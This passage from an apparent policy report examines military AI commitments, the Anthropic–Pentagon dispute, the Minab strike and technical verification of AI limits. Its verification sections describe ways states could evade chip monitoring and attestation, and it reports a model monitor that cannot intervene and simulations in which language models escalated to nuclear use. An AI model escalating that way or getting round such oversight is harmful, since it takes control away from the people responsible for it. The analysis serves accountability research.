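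The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Allies should worry about this exception most, because urgent needs are most common in war, which is when the limit would matter. As an outside check, Congress passed a law, recorded in AGORA, that gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver, including the reasons for it, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver should last. Foreign governments have no right to this notice and may never hear about a waiver.

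Outsiders know very little about how often the Pentagon has used the procedure. In 2019, seven years after the first version, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. Four years later the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about a particular weapon is reasonable, but the Pentagon, like the Review Court, could publish yearly totals. The Pentagon's would cover reviews, refusals and waivers.

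On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no version newer than the 2023 text appears to be public. In June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new version would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of AI targeting recommendations (Vincent, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

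Yearly review makes sense because the technology changes so fast. It also means that a foreign government needs to check any assurance based on the directive at least once a year.

A statute would be more durable. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive's review process into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and it would create a repository of failures and near misses. Inspectors could use such records, whereas they would find little to examine in the directive's language about judgment. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not detail what that judgment would look like. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the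 office that would test the systems. Congress was still working on the defence bill in late November.

### The prohibited uses of 2024

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and his administration published a framework alongside it. The framework set out what American military and intelligence agencies must not do with AI, and was the closest the United States had come to a public list of forbidden uses.

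Many of the prohibitions were narrower than they first appeared. Agencies could not use AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which the law already forbade, or to track people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, which did not cover tracking that also had another reason. Other prohibitions added more. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and they could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The list did not prohibit software that nominates targets.

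For other high-impact uses, the framework required agencies to test their systems, assess the risks and compile a yearly inventory for the president's national security adviser. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the required safeguards. The executive branch carried out all of these checks, and no foreign government took part.

The framework lasted nineteen months. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on its natural reading includes the framework. The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and orders new testing methods. It also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which was already illegal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security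 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of professing support for civil liberties without acting on it.

The new memorandum's privacy commitments refer repeatedly to American citizens. Biden's order on signals intelligence protects people of any nationality, so Europeans have a stronger written promise about how their messages are intercepted than about what AI may do with those messages afterwards. The memorandum has no public clause on nuclear decisions or casualty estimates. Some of the old prohibitions may survive in a classified annex or in agencies' internal rules, but an ally could rely on them only if Washington showed it the text.

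### Human control of nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office, Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Lima, and the two affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an agreement on "prohibiting AI control of autonomous weapons", which overstates it considerably, since the statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was not a treaty, and the two leaders did not define human control or provide for any inspection.

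The Lima statement was also narrower than the American rule in the 2024 framework, which covered actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. Suppose warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president with six minutes to choose orders a launch solely because of that report. This would not break the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

The promise is still more believable than its form suggests, because neither leader has much to gain from breaking it. A head of state who handed the launch decision to a machine would give up personal power and risk an accidental war. In Fearon's terms, the commitment problem is small. For the same reason, the statement is little evidence that either country would keep a limit that went against its interests, such as a ban on software that speeds up conventional strikes.

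Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement. The Senate's draft defence bill would turn part of it into American law by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

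The Biden administration announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, at an international summit in The Hague, and released a final text that November. Governments that endorse it promise to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test their systems, and be able to switch them off. The endorsers include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and, according to Grantland and colleagues, every EU member state.

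One clause of the declaration calls for methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". This is sensible engineering practice, but the auditors work for the government they are auditing. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not give endorsing states the right to see each other's audits. The final text also dropped the February version's commitment on human control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the declaration.

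The Hague summit in 2023 began a series known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China endorsed the joint statement there but not the "Blueprint for Action" agreed in Seoul in 2024, which the United States and more than 60 other countries supported. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the "Pathways to Action", which was meant to put the earlier principles into practice, and the United States and China were not among them.

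The United States had signed in Seoul, so when it later refused to sign, its government evidently expected even a non-binding declaration to have some drawback, perhaps criticism when its conduct fell short, or only the embarrassment of joining a process it disliked. Grantland and colleagues connect the decision with the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations. If that was the reason, the refusal reflected a general objection to international rules and does not prove that the Pentagon planned to do anything the text discouraged.

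| Promise | What it limits | Legal force, and who can end or waive it | Who checks, and what is public | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Development and use of autonomous weapons | Binds the Pentagon, which can rewrite it; the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review | Pentagon officials; Congress hears of waivers. Text public, individual reviews secret | In force; Trump has ordered a new version |
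| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI in general, through broad principles | Not binding; any endorser can leave | Each state checks itself | Apparently still standing |
| NSM-25 and framework (2024) | Listed uses by military and intelligence agencies | Bound agencies; the president could revoke it | Agencies and the White House. Framework public | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding; either leader can abandon it | Nobody | Apparently not withdrawn |
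| Pathways to Action (2026) | Military AI in general | Not binding | Each state checks itself | 35 signatories, without the United States or China |

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Efforts to reach a treaty have focused on autonomous weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017 and agreed on some principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.

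The experts have had more trouble agreeing on which weapons they are discussing. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states feared that this would exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a broader one might include guided missiles. Others thought that selecting a target already included identifying it. Each of these choices changes which existing weapons a government would have to restrict.

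A compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", gained support that year, partly because it could cover both an operator who approves each shot and one who sets the limits in advance. States still disagreed about its legal status. Austria and Pakistan argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance for complying with the law.

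The member states met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' three-year mandate. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The total in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes governments that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) shows. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

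*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the experts' task was to "elaborate" an instrument, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

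Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, regards the outcome as a defeat. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of discussion. Thöni is right that the experts now have a new task, since their previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. But the same states can block the result in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

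Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. The treaty could still be useful between allies that joined, particularly if they gave each other inspection rights that the larger powers would never accept.

### Why European law provides no standard

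The European Commission could judge American surveillance by comparing it with European law, but no equivalent law exists for military AI. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act's reasons include member states' responsibility for national security and the view that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If the police later use an army's software, the Act can apply to that use.

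The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The United States signed the convention under Biden, but in doing so it made no promise to its allies about weapons.

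The Commission could not test American limits on target nomination for essential equivalence, because the EU has no such limits to compare them with. The Court of Justice's rulings on passenger data offer some useful ideas, such as human re-examination of every match, but they bind border and police authorities, not armed forces. Two governments that wanted to certify each other would first have to write down a limit that both accepted for their own forces. That would at least avoid the American complaint about a double standard.

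### Declarations without inspectors

Supporters of declarations argue that officials can learn from shared wording what other governments expect, and that critics can use it to hold a government to account. They do not usually claim that a signature proves compliance. The history of Directive 3000.09 supports their argument. The Pentagon voluntarily adopted the phrase about human judgment in 2012, and fourteen years later a Senate committee with a Republican majority copied it into a bill. Gallego could ask what would happen to specific protections because the department had published them. Hiebert adds that smaller powers can maintain a code of conduct until the great powers see its value, as they might after a serious accident.

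Critics can answer that these texts give other states no way to check whether a government is keeping its promises. The wreckage of a drone strike does not show whether an operator approved the target, and none of the declarations entitles anyone to the records that might. A government that trusts these promises may therefore be worse off than one that assumes there are no limits. Hiebert reports that Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official, warned after A Coruña that negotiations on military AI risked losing touch with what armed forces were doing.

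Governments also fear that limiting their military AI, or disclosing the limits, would help an enemy. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, and Trump complains in his memorandum that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If a state reveals that its drones cannot attack without an operator's approval, its enemy knows that it can stop them by jamming the radio link.

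This is a strong argument against publishing technical details, but a weaker one against sharing them with an ally. Governments that exchange intercepted calls already trust each other with secrets of similar value, and one could let the other read its review files without releasing them to anyone else. None of the promises in the table gives an ally the right to read those files.

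## The Pentagon and its AI suppliers

An ally that cannot read the Pentagon's files may not learn much from its AI suppliers either. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Defense Department over two restrictions in the company's terms. The lawsuits that followed showed that Anthropic knew very little about what the armed forces did with its product.

### Two uses outside the contract

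American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These two restrictions later caused the dispute.

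Neither restriction would have helped the state that sends an ally telephone records. The surveillance clause protected Americans, and the records are about other people. The warfare clause covered lethal force that AI directs on its own. Software that suggests names to an officer would probably have counted as permitted intelligence analysis.

Anthropic could not have detected a breach. Judge Rita Lin recorded as undisputed that the restrictions were "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, without Anthropic's supervision.

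Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) describes the restrictions as partly built into the models. Training can make a model refuse requests, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But a model can refuse only what it recognises. An analyst could ask which of forty telephones spend the night at the same address without mentioning a weapon, and the model might not recognise the request as a restricted use.

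### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the department's use of Claude and make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

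Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept or be declared a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused in a public statement on 26 February. It agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but pointed out that its contracts had never included the two uses.

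The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Agencies that relied on Claude, including the Defense Department, had six months to replace it. The war on Iran began the following morning, while Claude was still in the department's systems.

### An elected government and its supplier

Hegseth argued mainly from democratic control. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, what a commander was allowed to do might also depend on which company had won the contract.

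Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical complaint. In a court declaration, he recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If his account is accurate, he was right to object, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

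Much of the department's argument is persuasive, and Amodei accepted its main premise. But a restriction that both sides agree on beforehand does not let the supplier veto a particular operation, and the department could have bought from someone else, with the help Amodei had repeatedly offered for the handover. The "all lawful uses" clause also gives elected legislators less control than Hegseth's argument implies, because the executive can rewrite limits such as the directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

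Allies should take seriously one part of the argument, that if only the government may limit what its armed forces do, only the government can give an assurance about those limits. A supplier's terms can't replace that assurance, because they apply to one product and the government can switch to another.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under that law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. She held that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

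By then the department had changed its case. In his original memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. In court the government backed away from the claim that the company had the access to do this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found even that hard to believe, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close".

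On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority therefore held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. The judges in the majority also accepted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use an old version for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

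Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older and narrower law. Their concern about future versions of Claude is reasonable, because a buyer cannot predict a model's behavior from its internal numbers and has to rely on testing. But that concern applies equally to any model that might replace Claude.

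On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the department was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

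One reason Michael gave for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic has denied that it meant to signal disapproval of any specific operation, Scientific American reported, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. Other suppliers have now seen the department count such a question against the company that asked it, and they are likely to ask fewer, which should worry anyone who hopes to learn about military AI from them.

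### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department as the department's relationship with Anthropic broke down. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows use "for all lawful purposes". The company still maintains that the department may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

OpenAI relies partly on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI operates its own safety software, including classifiers that flag prohibited requests, and can update the classifiers. Its employees with security clearances are "in the loop". The company concludes that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

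If this description is accurate, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could and has more power to interfere during an operation, which is what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. The appeals court offered a simpler explanation for why the department treated the two companies differently. OpenAI had signed a contract term that Anthropic refused, and the court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing this term, which "the Department deemed essential".

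Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published. Neither is neutral, since Amodei runs a competing company and OpenAI was describing its own product. A classifier can plausibly detect someone asking a model to choose targets, but it cannot track a name that an officer copies from the model's answer into another program. Overseers at the US Treasury similarly could not track a lead once it had left the building.

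The terms other suppliers accepted are less clear. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order would require the "any lawful use" clause in new contracts with all of them. In February more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist for limits like Anthropic's, Fortune reported. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

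### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans make the final decisions.

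The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

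All the more specific claims about AI's part in the strike come from the press. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. Its September investigation cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. They said at least 123 children were killed. Erfan (2026) relayed these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates them, because the Pentagon has published no such conclusion and the officials named AI as one of several causes.

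Bloomberg's account is consistent with Maven having worked as designed, since the software could have recommended a school as a target if the database still listed the site as a military building. The question would then be who should have noticed the mistake, and whether the system's speed left them time to do so.

Claude was still in the department's systems that day, but the inquiry remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude played any part. Anthropic could not have found out for itself, because it cannot see the department's prompts, according to undisputed evidence in Lin's court. It would have to ask the department or a contractor, and the department has already held one such question against it.

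David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was not a finding from the investigation. If he is right, the strike did not break Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, even if Claude helped select the school. The military's statement that humans make the final decisions would also be true. An ally that wants to prevent such a strike therefore needs a promise about how officers check a target, as well as a promise that an officer will approve it.

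### Records an ally cannot reach

Suppose the state that sent the telephone records later hears that its ally used them to choose a target. The ally's contract with its AI supplier would show the agreed terms, and perhaps that the supplier had asked for a limit and failed to get it, but not what any analyst did.

Usage logs come closer to that, because a full record of prompts and answers could show whether someone had entered the telephone numbers and asked for targets. The risk scores in Claude Gov are a crude version of such a record, but the customer controls them. An outsider would also need assurance that nobody had edited the logs, which is a technical problem. The logs of one model also would not show why a commander approved the strike.

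A supplier's employees with security clearances may understand the logs and notice an unusual pattern. But they could not lawfully pass classified information to a foreign government, and their employer wants to keep its contract. They might persuade the customer to correct a mistake without the ally learning of it.

An official investigation can put these pieces together. The Minab investigators could interview the people involved, which neither Anthropic nor a foreign government had the power to do. Officials from the review also gave Bloomberg a much fuller explanation than any supplier has offered. But the institution that carried out the strike also controls the report and has no obligation to share it with allies.

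A foreign government usually starts with less information than the supplier. It is not a party to the contract, does not help install the model and has no staff on the project. The public evidence about Anthropic's access exists largely because the company sued. The department disclosed some of the documents behind the designation only after Anthropic went to court, and the company's sworn statements described what it could and could not see. OpenAI's agreement has not led to a similar dispute, so outsiders know it mainly from the company's description. A supplier on good terms with its customer has little reason to reveal more, and an ally has no contract under which it could sue either of them.

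## What technical verification could show about AI use

An ally that cannot read another government's files might ask for technical evidence from the computers that run its AI. Researchers have proposed many ways to verify limits on AI through inspections, records or technical means. Most of this work concerns training very large models and using them on a large scale. These methods could help a state find out whether a rival had secretly trained a more powerful model, but they would reveal much less about whether an officer had let software choose a target.

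In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" in 2025 and still "limited" after the same effort.

### Counting chips

Most proposals start with computing hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and governments can restrict access to it. Only a few companies own enough of it to train the most advanced models.

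*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a state did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

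The same researchers described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy some of the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure the chips from outside. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence services.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on evasion and would have physical access to the chips. They wanted verification to make a secret training run take more than a hundred times as long. Baker and colleagues likewise allowed for chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users working together to deceive the inspectors.

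Those assumptions are severe for two friendly governments. An ally might not fully comply with a condition on shared intelligence, but it is unlikely to redesign its chips to hide this. Methods that would fail against a determined rival may therefore still be useful between allies.

The simplest method is a register of AI chips that lists their owners and locations. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips, check their identification numbers and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart thought states could start this within a year, because it mainly requires access. New chips are easier to register, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them.

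Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. A state can spread a training run across many small sites, and satellite photographs are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing a state could do, because the same chips can translate documents or rank targets.

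### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors could check a declared piece of work by repeating parts of it. The operator would supply the code and data to a computer that both sides trusted, which would rerun random segments and compare the results with the originals. Inspectors would also use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work the chips had done. If the declared work accounted for nearly all of it, the chips could have done little else.

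This accounting is better at detecting large violations than small ones. Even if the estimates were accurate to within 5%, a state could still hide the work of 500 chips in a data centre with 10,000, which is far more than a program that searches telephone records is likely to need.

Scher and Thiergart also suggested limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' written questions but could not exchange data with other groups quickly enough to help train a large model. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. But this would not prevent target nomination, because the restriction is designed to let finished models run.

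Secure hardware could provide more specific evidence. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. In a process called attestation, the chip can then use a secret key to sign a statement of which program it ran and on what data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties supply encrypted data to a program they have both inspected. The chip runs the program and signs the result, and neither party sees the other's data.

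Some commercial AI chips already have versions of these features. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together, then ran it on data that they did not want to show each other.

Ordinary encryption of the telephone records keeps out the ally's analysts as well as its targeting software. Confidential computing could ease this problem by using secure hardware, which would let the sending state encrypt the records so that only an agreed search program could read them. Analysts could look up a number but could not load the whole collection into another program. They could still copy individual results by hand.

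The protection fails if the ally can extract the secret key from a machine in its own building. Baker and colleagues are doubtful that this can be prevented. They report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the security features in existing AI chips prove inadequate, owners may have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In April 2026, Harack thought Confidential Computing was probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets that a great power was determined to obtain. He suggested a neutral data centre that both sides would oversee.

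Another option is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain how rival states might trust such a device. The states could design it together, station observers in the factories and inspect a random sample of the finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. They would almost always miss a single compromised device, and Aarne and Petrie say one may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

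In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of this device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. They thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could probably get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

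Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so states could introduce them sooner. They work best when a violation requires many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, asking only questions both governments have approved. Employees could also report violations anonymously and receive rewards. The researchers are unsure how well this would work, because a state could give the forbidden task to a small, carefully vetted group. The number of potential witnesses may also fall as AI does more of the engineering.

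A military unit that uses targeting software may already be such a group, and its members could go to prison for discussing their work with foreigners. The two governments could agree to let analysts answer a single question, such as whether anyone had run the supplied telephone records through software that nominates targets. A truthful answer would reveal little else. The agreement would not help if the analysts did not know what the software did with the records, or if they feared for their careers.

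### Decisions made on small devices

Baker and colleagues include restrictions on military models among the rules states might want to verify, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Scher and Thiergart leave autonomous weapons to other researchers. A program that ranks telephone numbers might need only one server, and a drone can carry the chip that recognises its targets, so a register of large data centres would not cover either system.

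Inspecting the weapon itself is a more direct approach. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers how to establish whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and which functions that AI could control. Such an inspection provides evidence of what the machine can do, but that evidence can quickly become outdated. For example, a drone might find and track targets automatically but need an operator's permission to fire, and removing that requirement could take only a software change.

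*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts verifying military AI with nuclear inspection. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, so inspectors used neutron detectors to tell them apart. Inspectors have no comparable way to determine what a military AI model will do. Researchers can partly interpret models' internal workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts generally accept as conclusive.

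The two researchers are especially worried about models that advise commanders. They cite simulations in which language models played national leaders and sometimes escalated suddenly, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Inspectors could run such tests on an ally's model, and secure hardware might confirm that the tested version was the one in use. But a model that behaved well in tests might behave differently in a war.

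Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring computing power only in military AI programmes, which would spare civilian developers. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but leave that hypothesis for others to test. The hypothesis seems doubtful for targeting software, because a small program working from an outdated list of buildings can send a missile into a school, and more computing power would not correct the list. Inspectors would also need to know which programmes were military, and an army can use a civilian model.

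### A sealed record of each attack

Inspectors might be able to check whether a person ordered a particular attack, even if they cannot prove that the weapon is unable to act alone. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper by two physicists for a group of scientists who wanted to ban autonomous weapons, proposes such a check. It describes verifying that software has no autonomous option as virtually impossible, and suggests instead that states keep evidence of human control over each attack and reveal it only if someone has good reason to question that attack.

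Suppose an operator fires a missile from a drone. The control console records what was on the screen, the commands it received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. They carry these codes in physical keys, and the weapon will not work without the keys. The state keeps the record of the moments up to and including the order to fire.

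A device attached to the console stores the time and a cryptographic hash of that record. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash or to recover a video from its hash.

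Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes and times but leave the records with the state. If an attack later came under suspicion, they would ask for its record and recalculate its hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the device sealed it.

Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to examination. A second box on the drone would record the missile's launch time and store the code from the console. The order must come before the launch, so a state could not let the drone attack by itself and fabricate an order afterwards.

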